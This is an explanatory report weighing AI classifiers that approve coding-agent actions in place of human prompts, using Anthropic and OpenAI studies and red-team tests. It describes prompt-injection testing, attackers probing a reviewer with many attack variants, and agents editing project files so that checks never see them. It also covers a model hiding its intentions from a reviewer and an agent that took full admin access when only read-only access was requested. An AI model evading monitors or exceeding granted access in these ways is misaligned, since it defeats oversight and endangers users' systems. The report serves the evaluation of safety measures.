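The classifier blocked about 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the safe ones, so it could not tell the two apart on these tasks (d′ was about zero). The 32% false-alarm rate is somewhat inflated because the agent often retried blocked commands one by one, and each retry counted again.

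The other 93 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode does not check, and 51 of them were unsafe. In the test environment, the lists of jobs and stored files were files in the project folder, so the agent could change them with an ordinary edit. Most projects are probably not set up this way, but some control live systems through files in that folder.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous and Anthropic's cases came from everyday work. They tested one model in April, and the classifier has changed since. The study also had no human reviewers. A developer who knew which jobs were theirs would have had information the classifier lacked, but might still have clicked "approve" without checking.

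Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

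Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no error rates of its own. It calls the work a pilot and lists unresolved questions for anyone building such a monitor, including what it means for a user to authorise an action. The same question underlies most of the misses Anthropic examined and the failures on Ji and colleagues' tasks. Apollo sells a monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in this field.

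Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models with permission checks turned off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not the classifier. By the calculation used earlier for planted failures, even after a perfect result on 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar ones.

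After auto mode became the default, a security researcher reported attacks that got past it in small tests, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Automatic review at OpenAI

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files and connections it can use, and needs approval only to go beyond those limits. With Auto-review, a second AI agent decides whether to give that approval.

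*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the rejected actions and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

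Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but users approve nearly everything, so their approval is weak evidence that those actions were safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving actions. They add that it is not meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

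In Trajectory Labs' test, attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. These results are better evidence than Claude's that automatic approval can reduce harm, because the unprotected model was easier to attack. But full access also removes the sandbox, so we can't tell from this test how much of the improvement came from the reviewer.

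### The case for replacing approval prompts

Software doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's controlled study, the testers' catch rate fell in longer sessions, but the classifier's did not. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers would have caught only 6 that the classifier missed.

Many users turn permission checks off, and for them the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check at all. Others have written broad rules that let almost any command through. Auto mode ignores those rules, so the classifier checks commands that would otherwise have run without a prompt.

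A separate reviewer model also avoids the conflict of roles that developers face, because it only judges the action and has no task to finish. Agents can have a similar conflict. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent trained to complete tasks may treat an approval rule as another obstacle.

An employee at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked it because the role gave far more access than the employee had requested. A developer who was expecting a prompt about billing access might well have approved it. Anthropic chose this example to support its product, so it isn't evidence of how often such blocks happen.

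### The case against

When many people use the same classifier, a single flaw affects all of them. If an attacker puts the same dangerous action before 50 developers, and each has a 13.6% chance of blocking it, the chance that nobody blocks it is less than 0.1%. The first person to notice could then warn the rest. A shared classifier that misjudges the action may let it through for all 50.

Judging by the controlled study, the classifier would still prevent more harm on average, but its failures are more likely to happen together. A correction to the classifier can also reach every user at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of people.

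Attackers can study a classifier before using an attack. Anyone with an account can test actions against it in private, and OpenAI has published Auto-review's code. If each version of an attack had an independent 7% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 32 versions would have about a 90% chance that at least one worked. The victim's security team would see only the version that worked. The vendor might notice repeated blocks on the attacker's account, but when a person refuses an action, the refusal can alert the organisation under attack.

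Most of the favourable evidence comes from companies that sell these agents. Anthropic ran or commissioned the controlled study, the session comparison and the two outside tests with good results. Ji and colleagues' study is independent, but its artificial tasks are a poor guide to everyday performance. Willison responded to the August announcement by deciding to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That limit doesn't depend on a person or a model judging an action correctly. Anthropic itself recommended isolated environments when it introduced auto mode.

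### The work left for people

Dangerous actions that get past the classifier are rarer than before, and harder to recognise because they have already been classified as acceptable. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 89% of those, about 1 in 9,000 of the actions that run is dangerous. People reading the logs are likely to miss a larger share of these, for the reasons given earlier about rare targets.

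Reviewers may also have more finished work to check. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive teams may have adopted auto mode first. The self-driving company Nuro lets agents work overnight and has people review the results in the morning. This is reasonable for code, but a morning review can't undo a data leak that happened overnight.

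The remaining prompts should be more worth reading. An action that a classifier has blocked is much more likely to be dangerous than one chosen at random, and the user has more time to consider it. But a user who hasn't followed the session may need to work out what the agent was doing before they can judge the request.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. For these changes, users can write rules that always require an approval prompt before certain commands, such as those that publish code, and administrators can ban other actions outright. But a prompt rule that matches the start of a command may miss the same action written another way.

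An organisation would still need to test whether people read these prompts, which is harder when there are so few. The five developers in the earlier test plan answered 30,000 prompts in 12 weeks, so 60 planted tests were barely noticeable. If automatic review cut the real prompts to 150, a reduction like the one at OpenAI, 60 tests would make up more than a quarter of the prompts the developers saw. They would come to expect tests, and their scores would no longer show how well they supervise when there are no tests.
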